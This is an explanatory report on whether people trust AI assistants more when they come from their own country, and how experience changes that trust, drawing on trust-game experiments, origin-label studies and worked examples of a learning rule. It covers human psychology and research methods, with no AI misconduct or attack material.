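# Do people trust AI systems from their own country or company more, and does a track record change that?

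## What counts as bias in trust, and how experience should change it

People tend to trust members of their own group more than outsiders, and economists and psychologists have measured that tendency for decades with games played for real money. It could also affect trust in AI assistants, because most of them come from a recognisable company and country. The American company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and the Chinese company DeepSeek makes a rival assistant of the same name. A person choosing between them usually knows where each comes from well before knowing how often each is right.

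Suppose an American accountant asks two assistants whether a client may deduct the cost of a home office, and they give identical answers. One assistant is labeled "developed in the United States" and the other "developed in China". The accountant forwards the American assistant's answer to the client but spends twenty minutes checking the Chinese assistant's answer against the tax code. Because the answers are identical, the difference in treatment must come from the labels.

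There are three separate questions about the accountant's trust in the two assistants. The first is whether there is a gap before the accountant has seen either one work. The second is whether the gap shrinks as the answers turn out right or wrong. The third is whether any of it remains after long experience. A study can answer one of these without answering the others. For example, a survey taken on a single day can detect a gap, but it can't show whether the gap is permanent or about to close.

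### Trust, reliance and the trust game

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party, expecting a good outcome but risking a bad one. Duncan, Tölch and colleagues (2023) define trust between people in nearly the same way in *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*. How much trust someone needs depends on what they could lose. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick needs hardly any, while the accountant, who could lose a client, needs more.

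Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as following its advice or forwarding it unchecked. It can differ from the trust the person reports. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. So a difference in reported trust does not establish a difference in reliance, or vice versa.

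A person can also trust a system in one respect and distrust it in another. Competence trust is the belief that the system works well, and goodwill trust is the belief that the system, or the people behind it, are honest and mean well. The accountant might think the Chinese assistant is able to read the tax code and still not want to paste a client's finances into it. Researchers also call competence trust functionality trust or cognitive trust, and they use human-like trust or affective trust for the nearest thing to goodwill trust. Some of these terms match only roughly. Affective trust, for example, includes an emotional bond, which a user could feel towards a chatbot without having any view about its makers' honesty.

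Some philosophers argue that genuine trust requires a partner with motives, so people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be right about AI, but point out that it doesn't change the psychology, since people do treat AI systems as things they can trust. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon".

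Much of the evidence on trust between people comes from the trust game. One player, the sender, receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to another player, the receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the sender passes 10 euros, the receiver gets 30. If he then returns 15, he keeps 15 and she gains 5. He is also free to return nothing, in which case she loses her 10. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

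In a one-shot game, the pair play a single round and the sender decides before seeing anything the receiver does, so her choice reflects her prior, the expectation she starts with. In a repeated game, she meets the same receiver many times and a track record builds up. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies, describe this as a change from initial trust, which people extend to someone they know nothing about, to evidence-based trust in that partner.

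The game does not carry over neatly to AI. Researchers have had AI systems play the receiver, but, as Everett and colleagues note, an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so returning 15 euros is probably no sacrifice. Giving money back also takes no skill, so the game mostly measures goodwill, while a record of right and wrong answers mostly measures competence. How quickly people learn to trust a fair partner is therefore a somewhat different question from how quickly they learn to trust an accurate chatbot.

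### When a gap is not a bias

A person's ingroup is a group they belong to or identify with, and an outgroup is any other group. Ingroup bias is trusting the ingroup more than the outgroup when the available evidence about their conduct does not justify the difference. There can be good reasons to expect less of a foreign system, so trusting it less is not always bias. The law of its home country may give the government access to users' data. Its makers may have to censor certain topics. It may handle the user's language or tax code less well than a local product does.

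Such reasons are specific to the use. Censorship of Chinese politics is a sound reason to doubt a Chinese assistant's account of Chinese politics, but it has very little to do with questions about home offices. It doesn't justify distrusting the assistant equally on both. A justified prior can also turn out wrong in a particular case without having been a bias. If most foreign tax tools the accountant had tried were unreliable, low trust in the next one would be sensible, even if that one was excellent. It would be biased to hold the low opinion without such experience, or to keep it after the tool had produced excellent results.

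Comparisons of two real products cannot separate these possibilities. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both domestic and international AI products, and asked them to rate DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50) and had a larger lead on affective trust (3.44 against 3.18). Some of this gap may be favouritism towards the home product, but the products also differ. Chinese users reach ChatGPT through VPNs and mirror services, DeepSeek is better adapted to the Chinese language and local expressions, and any foreign provider raises questions of data sovereignty. One item on the affective scale asks whether the respondent would share work progress, emotional state and creative ideas with the system. A respondent who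 worries about data leaving the country would score ChatGPT low on that item even without any ingroup feeling. Not all the differences favour DeepSeek, since its content filtering should, if anything, count against it.

A fairer test holds the system constant and varies only the origin label, the statement of which country or company made it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) did this with 403 American adults in *The persuasive power of large language models*. Each participant read a description of a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, and rated their trust in it before using it. Both chatbots were the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Since participants had not yet seen how the chatbot behaved, the ratings captured only their priors. Human-like trust, which concerns the system's intentions, was lower for the supposedly Chinese system by about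 a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26), a small effect. Functionality trust, which concerns its ability, did not differ.

Even this design leaves some room for argument, because the label itself gives participants information. A participant who reads "Chinese" may think of data law and trust the system less for that reason, which would be an inference from origin and possibly a fair one. The design does rule out any explanation based on the system's actual behaviour. To narrow the explanations further, researchers could let people watch identical conduct under both labels and see whether the gap survives on matters to which the conduct is relevant. They could also run the experiment in both countries. If Americans and Chinese both trusted the Chinese-labelled system less, the cause would be a shared low expectation of Chinese systems, not ingroup bias. Liu and colleagues sampled only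 Americans, so their result cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Trust also has to be compared with a system's actual reliability, because the size of a gap in trust between two systems doesn't show whether users trust one too much or the other too little. How well trust matches reliability is called calibration. Suppose a domestic and a foreign system both give good answers 80% of the time. A user who expects 80% from the domestic system and 50% from the foreign one undertrusts the foreign system by 30 points. A user who expects 95% and 65% has the same 30-point gap, but half of it is overtrust of the domestic system, so that user will accept some of its mistakes.

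### The learning rule

Studies of trust commonly describe the effect of experience with one line of arithmetic:

V(new) = V + a(r − V)

V is the person's current expectation, a number between 0 and 1. For an AI assistant, it can stand for the chance that the next answer will be good. The outcome of the latest use, r, is 1 if the answer was good and 0 if it was bad, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much each outcome changes the expectation. If a is 0, the expectation never changes, and if a is 1, it always equals the latest outcome. V(new) is the expectation for the next use, and the first V is the prior.

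The rule is called the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and psychologists used it to explain how animals and people learn associations long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Duncan and colleagues fitted a version of it to their trust game between people, using each player's trustworthiness ratings from before the game as the starting value, and found an average learning rate of 0.16. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers fitted a related rule to 200 people who judged, over 50 rounds, whether an AI system's answers were correct. Their version has separate learning rates for rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong. Other models let the learning rate change over time. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), it rises after a large prediction error, so a surprised person learns faster for a while.

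In the accountant example, with numbers invented to show the arithmetic, trust starts at 0.80 for the domestic assistant and 0.50 for the foreign one. Both assistants succeed 80% of the time, and a = 0.1. After one good answer, trust in the foreign assistant rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55. After one bad answer, it falls to 0.45. Since four out of five answers are good, the average after one round is 0.53. Trust in the domestic assistant rises to 0.82 after a success and falls to 0.72 after a failure, but on average it stays at 0.80, which matches its success rate.

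The gap has fallen from 0.30 to 0.27, and it keeps shrinking by a tenth each round. The expected gap after n rounds is 0.30 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.10 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 20. On these assumptions, a fairly large starting gap mostly disappears within a few weeks of ordinary use, without anyone having to talk to the accountant about bias.

These are averages, and one person's trust fluctuates. Because a stays fixed, each new success or failure changes V however long the person has been using the system. With these numbers, trust in either assistant eventually fluctuates around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.13 (if their successes and failures are independent). An expected gap of 0.04 would be too small to detect in any single user. Experiments therefore need many participants to detect what remains of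 a bias after learning, and a small study that finds no gap at the end does not rule one out.

### Three ways a gap can last

The favorable result above depends on the accountant learning at a reasonable speed, learning from both assistants in the same way, and using both. The table shows the expected gap when one of these conditions fails. The starting values and the true success rate of 80% are unchanged, and the numbers are again illustrations, not data.

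| Rounds | Equal learning (a = 0.1) | Slow learning (a = 0.02) | Foreign failures count double | Foreign system never tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Slow learning is the mildest case. The gap still shrinks toward zero, but at a = 0.02 it takes about 34 rounds to halve, compared with between six and seven at a = 0.1, and most experiments would be over by then. A low learning rate can also be rational. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) contrasts the fixed rate of the Rescorla-Wagner rule with that of a Bayesian learner, who weighs each new outcome against all the evidence so far. The Bayesian's rate falls with every trial because each new outcome is a smaller share of the total evidence. If the accountant's 0.50 rested on the equivalent of 50 earlier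 trials of foreign software, 20 rounds with an 80% success rate would correctly raise it only to about 0.59. If it rested on the equivalent of five trials, the same 20 rounds would raise it to 0.74. Whether slow learning is a symptom of bias therefore depends on whether the person has as much earlier evidence as their slow learning implies.

Some evidence from people suggests that a bad reputation slows learning. In 13 of the trust-game studies in their meta-analysis, Duncan and colleagues compared partners with a good, bad or neutral reputation for honesty or moral conduct, which participants had learned about before the game. When the partner had a bad reputation, participants adjusted their investment to what the partner gave back only about a third as much as when the reputation was neutral. This could partly be because trust that starts low has less room to fall when the partner turns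 out to be unfair. But trust also rose less with partners who turned out to be fair, and a low starting point cannot explain that. These reputations concerned an individual's character, so applying the result to a country label on an AI system would be a guess.

Unequal learning is worse, because more experience does not correct it. Suppose the foreign assistant's failures count double, with a = 0.2 for its failures and 0.1 for its successes, while nothing changes for the domestic assistant. Trust in the foreign assistant stops rising when the average increase equals the average decrease, where 0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.2 × 0.2 × V. This gives V = 0.67, which is 0.13 below the 0.80 that the assistant's success rate warrants, and the gap would remain even after a thousand rounds.

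*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that an automated system's failures move people's trust much more than its successes do. But this would not keep a gap in trust open if it applied equally to domestic and foreign systems. If the accountant counted each failure twice for both assistants, trust in both would settle at 0.67, and the gap would close slightly faster than with equal learning. The accountant would be too suspicious of both assistants, but equally so. The gap would last only if the accountant gave extra weight to just one assistant's failures, for example by treating a domestic error as a slip and a foreign error as proof of what the system is really like. So a finding that people overreact to AI mistakes is little evidence of national bias unless the study also compares reactions to the same mistake when the system is labeled domestic and when it is labeled foreign.

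The last route requires no mistake in learning. If the accountant never opens the foreign assistant, there is no r to put into the rule, and trust stays at 0.50. Much the same happens if the accountant simply uses whichever assistant currently seems better. Trust in the domestic one starts at 0.80 and would have to drop below 0.50 before the foreign one got a turn. The quickest way for that to happen is five failures in a row, which has odds of about one in 3,000 at a failure rate of one in five. Even then, a single bad answer from the foreign assistant would be enough to send the accountant back. Continued use corrects too high an opinion of the domestic assistant, but too low an opinion of the foreign one persists because the accountant rarely or never uses it.

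Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested this mechanism outside AI. Participants drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. In an opening phase that they believed to be random, they saw twelve draws from one bag and four from the other. This imbalance can lead people to associate the bag they see more often with the more common outcome. Participants then chose freely between the bags and saw only the result from the bag they picked. In the experiment where balls either won points or did nothing, the false impression did not last. Where balls either lost points or did nothing, participants' choices showed signs of a lasting bias, as did their estimates of how the two bags compared. These experiments alone cannot establish that the pattern extends to AI systems. If it does, false impressions should persist most among people whose main concern is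 avoiding harm, such as a leak of client data or a tax penalty.

Many experiments rule this out by design. In the trust game of Duncan and colleagues, players who kept their money still learned whether the partner would have paid them back. This feedback helps players learn and makes the game a good test of whether people can update their beliefs. We learn less from it about a user who has one assistant on their phone and no particular reason to install another.

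Even people who use the foreign system every day face a version of the same problem when they judge goodwill. The accountant can find out whether a tax answer was right but usually does not find out whether the company kept the client's data to itself, so r may never be available for that question. Liu and colleagues found the starting gap in human-like trust, the kind for which a long run of correct answers provides the least evidence.

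## How much people favour their own group when they know nothing else

In one-shot games, people who know only a stranger's group, such as nationality or ethnicity, risk or give away somewhat more money if the group is their own. None of these experiments involved an AI system, so people may or may not show the same favouritism when they first use a chatbot.

### The average gap

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, found that people cooperated more with members of their own group by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If the decisions follow a bell curve, a randomly picked decision about an ingroup member is more generous than one about an outgroup member about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no favouritism.

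"Cooperation" here covers several games, and only some of them involve trust.

| Role in the game | What the player decides | What it measures | Can the player's expectations of the partner matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of their own money to give to a passive partner | Generosity | No |
| Allocator | How to divide money between two other people | Favouritism | No |
| Player in a social dilemma | Whether to pay a cost that benefits the partner or the group | Cooperation | Yes |
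| Sender in a trust game | How much to hand over in the hope of a return | Trust | Yes |
| Receiver in a trust game | How much to give back | Trustworthiness | No, since the sender has already moved |

The gap was small in dictator games (d = 0.19) and larger in social dilemmas (d = 0.42), where each player's earnings depend on what the other does. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) reviews this literature and reports that trust-game senders also favoured their own group more than dictators did. Balliet and colleagues found more favouritism when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. This makes sense if players hope for special treatment, because a partner can't favour you for being in their group without knowing that you are.

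They also concluded that the gap comes from people doing more for their own group, rather than from hostility to the other. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, reached a similar conclusion across a much wider range of countries than most such experiments cover. Participants in their study also cooperated more with both groups when their own reputation was at stake. If users of AI systems behave the same way, they are more likely to trust the domestic system too much than the foreign one too little, but this is a guess based on how people treat each other.

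### Nationality divides people less than one might expect

Lane (2016), in *Discrimination in the laboratory*, collected 441 results from 77 economics studies and found significant discrimination between groups in only about a third of cases. This may differ from what Balliet and colleagues found partly because, as Polipciuc notes, their criteria exclude two-thirds of Lane's studies. Counting significant results also makes a small effect look rarer than it is. An experiment with 50 people in each of two conditions would detect a true gap of 0.32 standard deviations only about 35% of the time, so small experiments could report discrimination in a third of cases even if the gap were present in all of them.

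Lane's comparison between kinds of group matters more for AI nationality. Discrimination was strongest between socially or geographically distinct groups, weaker between artificial groups that experimenters created on the spot, and weaker still between groups defined by ethnicity or nationality.

It seems odd that an arbitrary label should divide people more than nationality does. In *On the social inappropriateness of discrimination*, Barr, Lane and Nosenzo (2017) tested one explanation on British and Chinese students at the University of Nottingham. Each student divided £16 between two others, one from their own group and one from the other, and could keep none of it. For 120 students, the groups were British and Chinese, while another 120 were grouped by whether they had blindly drawn a green or a yellow ball from a bag.

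Most students split the money evenly. More did so when the recipients were a compatriot and a foreigner (83.3%) than when one had the student's ball colour and the other didn't (69.2%). Only 4.2% gave everything to their compatriot, while 12.5% gave everything to the person with the same colour of ball. Nobody in either version gave more to the person from the other group.

The students also rated how socially appropriate each possible split was, and could earn £8 if their rating matched another group member's. When the groups were based on ball colour, 18% rated giving everything to one's own group as at least somewhat appropriate, compared with 5% when the groups were based on nationality. Barr and colleagues concluded that people hold back from favouring compatriots partly because they think others would disapprove. But the two versions differ in other ways. For example, the ball-colour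 groups were new, and people may draw sharper boundaries around new groups. Chinese students who chose to study in Britain are also probably less wary of British people than the average person in China.

If disapproval does reduce national favouritism, these games could understate how much people favour their own country's products. Someone who would be embarrassed to short-change a Chinese student may not be embarrassed to avoid a Chinese chatbot. These experiments give no evidence either way.

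### Eighteen cents in ten dollars

In *Did the Outbreak of COVID-19 … Increase In-Group Bias in the United States?*, Grimalda, Murtin and colleagues (2026) measured in-group bias in trust by running trust games with two samples of American adults, 1,090 in 2017 and 1,120 in 2020. Each sample was representative by age, gender and income. The analysis covers the White, African American and Hispanic participants, who each had $10 and decided how much to send to a receiver from each of those three groups.

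In 2017, participants sent an average of 18 cents more to their own group. White senders, for instance, sent $5.73 to White receivers and $5.54 to African American ones. African American senders favoured their own group more, sending $4.78 to African American receivers and $4.40 to White ones. Both gaps are smaller than the overall difference of about a dollar between White and African American senders, so the sender's group predicted the amount better than whether the receiver belonged to the same group.

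The 18 cents equal 0.06 standard deviations, far below the 0.32 in the meta-analysis. One reason may be that the senders knew the receivers had made their decisions in an earlier round, without knowing the sender's group. Senders could still believe that their own group was more honest in general, but they couldn't expect special treatment for belonging to it.

Grimalda and colleagues had predicted that the pandemic would widen the gap, on the theory that people favour their own group more when disease threatens. Instead, the gap had fallen from 18 cents to 10 by the summer of 2020, though a drop of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.172). A further test excluded only changes larger than about 19 cents in either direction, so it couldn't rule out a change as large as the original gap. The results therefore don't establish that favouritism changes with circumstances, but they do count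 against the prediction that it would rise sharply.

The decline was statistically significant among participants who did not place themselves on the political right, and close to zero among those who did. But the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the groups changed differently. The second survey also took place during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which makes it hard to attribute any change to the pandemic alone.

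### Liking one's own group, or expecting more from it

A sender might give more to a compatriot because they would rather a compatriot have the money, however much comes back, or because they expect a compatriot to return more. Economists call the first taste-based discrimination and the second statistical discrimination. Both motives can produce the same amount sent, so researchers need other ways to tell them apart.

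One way to separate preferences from expectations is to use a game in which expectations can't affect the player's earnings. The students in Nottingham had nothing to gain from either recipient, so the 16.7% who favoured their compatriot must have had some other motive, such as liking their own group. In a rougher comparison, the meta-analysis found that favouritism was a little under half as large in dictator games, where only preferences can affect choices, as in social dilemmas, where expectations can too. Expectations would explain the difference if the games were otherwise alike, but they differ in other ways.

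Grimalda and colleagues also asked participants how much they expected to get back if they sent $5. Across the whole sample, people expected 12 cents more from their own group in 2017 and 18 cents more in 2020, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. In 2017, African American senders sent 37 cents more to African American than to White receivers without expecting any more back from them. By 2020 they expected 93 cents more from African American receivers, but the gap in what they sent had grown only to 46 cents. Their expectations changed much more than their behaviour, as would happen if much of the gap in sending were due to preference. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 120 African American senders in each year.

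A third approach holds the odds constant and changes who decides. Polipciuc describes a design by the economists Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which a player can take a safe $10 or trust a partner, who then either splits the money fairly, leaving the player with $15, or keeps most of it, leaving the player with $8. The player states the lowest chance of a fair split at which they would take the risk. Other players answer the same question when a random device makes the partner's choice. If people demand better odds from a person than from a device, they seem to dislike being betrayed as well as losing money.

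People might also favour their own group by minding betrayal by an outsider more, even if they expect equal honesty from both groups. Polipciuc tested this with a stricter version of the design, on students randomly assigned to social groups. She found no difference in aversion to betrayal by members of their own group and another group, either one month or seven months after the groups formed. She also found no overall gap in trust. An earlier experiment by Bacine and Eckel did find that people were more averse to betrayal by outsiders, but its design did not keep expectations constant.

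Taken together, these studies suggest that preference matters at least as much as expectation. Lane concludes that preference drives the general pattern of discrimination against outgroups, while expectation matters in specific instances. His breakdown for trust-game senders, as Polipciuc reports it, is more mixed. Among studies that tried to separate the two causes and found at least one of them, ten cases went against the outgroup and ten went in its favour. Preference played a part in 18 of the 20. So a preference for one group over another is common among senders, but it isn't always for their own. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of research on economic games, describes the balance between the two causes as unclear, which seems right on this evidence.

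### Expectations can be wrong, and preferences can last

An expectation about a group may be accurate. In a trust game in Zurich, the economists Falk and Zehnder found that people sent more money to residents of wealthier districts, who did return more. Aidenberger, Rauhut and Rössel (2020) describe that experiment in *Is participation in high-status culture a signal of trustworthiness?* and report a different result from their own online trust games between lovers of classical music and lovers of folk music. Each group trusted its own members more and expected more back from them, but those members did not reliably return more, so at least part of the favouritism rested on a false belief.

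False beliefs of this kind are easier to correct than a preference for one's own group, because the outgroup's conduct can show that they are wrong. Polipciuc points out that telling people how often members of a group cooperate can reduce discrimination if the true figure is higher than they think. A preference doesn't depend on how people expect the outgroup to behave, so good conduct by the outgroup doesn't contradict it.

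Suppose the accountant has used both tax assistants for a long time and now expects each to be right 80% of the time. If the accountant also values giving business to a domestic company as much as five percentage points of accuracy, they will choose the domestic assistant every time. This choice does not come from a mistake about either system, so more evidence that the two are equally good will not change it. The accountant will choose the foreign assistant only if it is right more than 85% of the time.

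The size of a gap in a trust game can therefore mislead. A sender can express a slight preference by moving a few cents from one receiver to another, as Grimalda's participants did. A person who uses only one assistant can't divide the choice this way, so even a slight preference decides it when two assistants seem equally good. To tell the causes apart after a long track record, researchers would need to ask people both which system they use and how often they expect each one to be right. If people expect the same accuracy from both but still choose the domestic system, a wrong expectation about accuracy is not the reason.

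## What happens when partners behave fairly or unfairly over repeated trust games

Psychologists have had people play repeated games with partners of different ethnicities and nationalities to test whether a partner's behavior closes a gap in trust between groups. Their results conflict. The partners were people, or computer programs that participants usually took for people, so applying the results to AI systems is an extrapolation.

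### A gap that disappeared

The clearest case of a vanishing trust gap is a 2023 experiment by Duncan and colleagues, in which White adults in Germany played with White and Arab partners. The researchers chose Arab partners because earlier studies had found considerable prejudice against Arabs and Muslims in Germany. They tested 80 people and analysed 73, after excluding five who did not identify as White and two who pressed the same button throughout. Each participant first rated photographs of twelve men, six White and six Arab, for how trustworthy they seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

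The participants then played 180 rounds of a simplified trust game. In each round they had 4 euros and could either keep 2 and give the partner 2, which ended the round, or trust the partner with all 4. If they handed over all 4, the experimenters doubled the money to 8 euros, and the partner either returned 4 or kept all 8.

Participants believed they were playing against the recorded decisions of real people, but Duncan and colleagues had programmed the responses. Fair partners returned the money in 75% of rounds and unfair partners in 25%, and each ethnic group contained both kinds. On average, trusting a fair partner left the participant with 3 euros and trusting an unfair one left 1 euro, so the best strategy was to always trust fair partners and never trust unfair ones, whatever their ethnicity. Participants played 36 rounds with each of the four types of partner, and another 36 with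 a lottery that paid out half the time.

The design made learning unusually easy. Participants got feedback even when they kept their money. After one second, a coloured oval also covered the partner's face, with a different colour for each combination of ethnicity and fairness. Participants could therefore have ignored the faces and still done well by learning which colours marked fair partners.

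Before the game, participants rated White partners 4.59 on average and Arab partners 4.16, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation (g = 0.46). Afterwards, they rated fair partners far above unfair ones (g = 1.32), and the gap between ethnic groups was no longer significant. Among fair partners, the gap was almost zero (g = −0.03). Among unfair partners it was larger, apparently with White partners rated lower, but it was not significant (g = −0.28, p = 0.076).

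### Mostly, the ingroup lost trust

In this experiment, the gap closed mostly because participants came to trust the ingroup less, rather than the outgroup more. Ratings of unfair White partners fell by about one standard deviation (g = −1.01). Ratings of fair Arab partners rose by less than a third as much (g = 0.30), and this rise narrowly missed significance after Duncan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.058). Ratings of fair White partners and unfair Arab partners did not change significantly.

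This is what we would expect if ingroup bias is mainly extra trust in one's own group rather than hostility to the other, as one-shot games suggest. People who trust their ingroup too much have to lower that trust, and an ingroup member's bad behavior is the most direct reason to do so.

But ingroup members don't always behave badly. If every partner had been fair, the gap could have closed only if participants had raised their opinion of the Arab partners, and the experiment provides little evidence that they would have. The fair Arab partners happened to look more trustworthy from the start (4.34) than the unfair ones (3.98). If the fair White partners started near the White average of 4.59, the initial gap between fair partners was only about a quarter of a point, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the gap after the game runs from −0.34 to 0.28, which includes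 a gap of that size, so the original gap may have remained.

The accountant's two tax assistants are closer to this case because both give good answers 80% of the time. The German experiment is more informative about a domestic assistant that keeps failing.

Even the finding that the ingroup's bad conduct mattered most is uncertain. Duncan and colleagues tested directly whether the effects of fair and unfair conduct differed between White and Arab partners. They found no significant difference (p = 0.10), but by their own calculation they had too few participants to detect a difference of the size they observed. They also had no comparison group that rated the same faces twice without playing, so some of the convergence in ratings of White and Arab partners could have come from simply rating them a second time. Repeated rating cannot explain, however, why participants ended up rating fair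 partners so far above unfair ones.

### One learning rate for everyone

Duncan and colleagues also fitted seven models to each person's decisions to study how participants learned. Most were versions of the learning rule described earlier. Some had separate learning rates for gains and losses, or for partners who returned the money and partners who kept it. Two models involved no learning. In one, the player knew the true odds from the start, and in the other, the player never changed their first impression.

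The researchers had predicted separate learning rates for gains and losses, and expected them to depend on the partner's ethnicity. But the model with a single learning rate fitted best for 52 of the 73 participants. Giving that model separate rates for White and Arab partners made the fit worse.

This counts against one possible reason for a lasting gap, that people give extra weight to the outgroup's failures. At the average learning rate of 0.16, someone who learns equally from both groups would keep about 12% of the starting gap after 12 rounds with each type of partner, a third of the game, and about 0.2% after all 36.

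However, the comparison penalises each additional learning rate, so it favours a single rate unless a second one improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. It could therefore miss a modest difference between the groups, and the ratings are some reason to suspect one. Suppose that ratings from 1 to 7 correspond to expected chances of repayment from 0 to 1. On that scale, unfair White partners started at about 0.60 and unfair Arab partners at about 0.50, and both then repaid in 25% of rounds. If participants learned equally from both groups, their expectations should fall by about 0.35 for the White partners and 0.25 for the Arab partners. The actual fall was very large for the White partners and not detectable for the Arab partners, although the sample was big enough to detect a change of 0.30 standard deviations. Participants may have resented unfairness more from their own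 group, a tendency for which Duncan and colleagues cite earlier research. Alternatively, trustworthiness ratings may not work like probabilities.

Participants shifted their investments towards fair partners as the game went on, but the partner's ethnicity still predicted how often they invested (p = 0.01), and this effect did not change significantly from one block of rounds to the next. The claim that the bias vanished therefore rests on what participants said about their partners and is less well supported by their investments.

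### Nine new Arab faces

After the game, participants rated 147 faces they had not played against, only nine of which were Arab. They rated the Arab faces 0.23 points below the White faces, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.124). Duncan and colleagues took this as a sign that the reduction in bias had extended to strangers, but warned that nine faces were too few for them to be confident.

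A follow-up sample makes the result look even weaker. Eighty-three people who had never played the game rated Arab faces from the same pool 0.28 points below White ones, a significant difference (p = 0.041). The estimate for players was nearly identical but not significant, so there is hardly any evidence that the game changed how participants saw new people.

The researchers included Turkish faces to see whether the effect would extend to another outgroup, but the follow-up sample showed no bias against Turkish faces, so there was none to reduce. The game also had no detectable effect on a test of how quickly people associate Arab-sounding names with negative words. Participants who took this test after the game showed about as much bias as those who took it before.

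### When people start by trusting foreigners more

Experiments with nationality, the grouping closest to this report's question, have produced a different pattern. In *Group-based Biases Influence Learning about Individual Trustworthiness*, Vermue, Seger and Sanfey ran three repeated trust games with Dutch and British students. Each student played 15 rounds with each of eight partners, four from their own country and four from elsewhere in Europe. In every round the student had 10 tokens, which gave them a chance of real money, and chose how many to send to the partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent.

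The partners were again programmed, with trustworthy ones returning 45% to 70% of the tripled amount and untrustworthy ones returning 0% to 35%. A sender breaks even when a partner returns a third of the tripled amount, so senders always gained tokens from trustworthy partners and nearly always lost tokens to untrustworthy ones.

The table shows the average number of tokens sent, with partners from the student's own country listed first and foreign partners second.

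| Participants | First round, all partners | Last round, trustworthy partners | Last round, untrustworthy partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 Dutch students | 4.61 / 5.39 | 7.72 / 8.81 | 2.94 / 2.06 |
| 59 British students, partners from several countries | 4.63 / 5.17 | 7.32 / 7.78 | 3.44 / 3.59 |
| 107 British students, Austrian partners | 4.90 / 4.99 | 6.21 / 6.82 | 1.92 / 2.10 |

In the Dutch study and the British study with partners from several countries, students trusted foreigners more from the first round, the reverse of the usual finding. Vermue and colleagues think this is mostly because university students tend to hold egalitarian views. The Dutch may also see themselves as frugal, since the Dutch students expected foreign partners to return 47% of the money and Dutch partners only 40%. In that British study, students' scores on a questionnaire about wanting to appear socially desirable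 did not predict how much they sent, so concern about appearances is not an obvious explanation. Students in the same study who identified strongly with being British did favour British partners, while those who identified weakly favoured foreigners. This suggests that sharing a nationality with someone may not be enough to make a person see them as part of a group they care about. But the other two studies found no such pattern, so it may not be reliable.

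Vermue and colleagues chose Austrians for the last British study because British students in a pilot survey saw them as about as trustworthy and generous as the British. As intended, the students started the study without a preference.

The preference for foreigners did not go away when partners were trustworthy. In the Dutch study, participants sent foreigners 0.78 tokens more than compatriots in the first round, across all partners, and 1.09 more in the last round, when partners were trustworthy. In the study with Austrian partners, the preference was absent at the start but appeared during the game. All three last-round differences favored foreigners, but only the Dutch one was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.006, against 0.099 and 0.080 in the two British studies). Over the whole game, the British students also sent significantly more to trustworthy Austrians than to trustworthy compatriots.

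With untrustworthy partners, no significant difference remained in any of the three studies. The students had learned to distrust compatriots and foreigners about equally.

### Why good conduct might leave a gap open

A single learning rate cannot produce this pattern. When both groups behave alike, it would shrink a starting gap in trust and would never create one between partners who start equal. At the rate Duncan and colleagues estimated, about 7% of the gap would remain after 15 rounds.

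Vermue and colleagues discuss complexity-extremity theory, which the psychologist Patricia Linville proposed in 1982. It holds that people have a simpler picture of outgroups than of their own group, so each new piece of information about an outgroup member changes their opinion more. Trustworthy foreign partners should therefore gain more trust than trustworthy compatriots, and untrustworthy foreign partners should lose more. The results fit the first prediction but not the second. In the study with Austrian partners, students started without a preference but cut their investments in untrustworthy Austrians more slowly than in untrustworthy compatriots.

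A preference like the one discussed in the previous section could also produce this pattern. A student who likes being generous to foreigners earns money on every extra token sent to a trustworthy foreign partner, but loses money by being generous to an untrustworthy one. The student would then favour foreigners only when they are trustworthy, even with an accurate view of every partner. Vermue and colleagues' ratings don't quite fit this explanation, because students in the study with Austrian partners also rated the foreigners more positively after the game. Still, students who favour foreigners in their investments may also do so in their ratings.

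In the German experiment and these three studies, a partner's group stopped making much difference when the partner behaved badly. The results differ for partners who behaved well. Duncan and colleagues suggest that their participants learned better because they saw the partner's decision in every round. But in a later meta-analysis, they found no detectable difference in learning between games with and without this kind of feedback. Other differences between the studies could matter as much. In the German experiment, colours sorted the partners by fairness, participants made an all-or-nothing choice, and the claim about bias came from ratings. Vermue and colleagues let students send any number of tokens, so a small preference could show up in the amounts.

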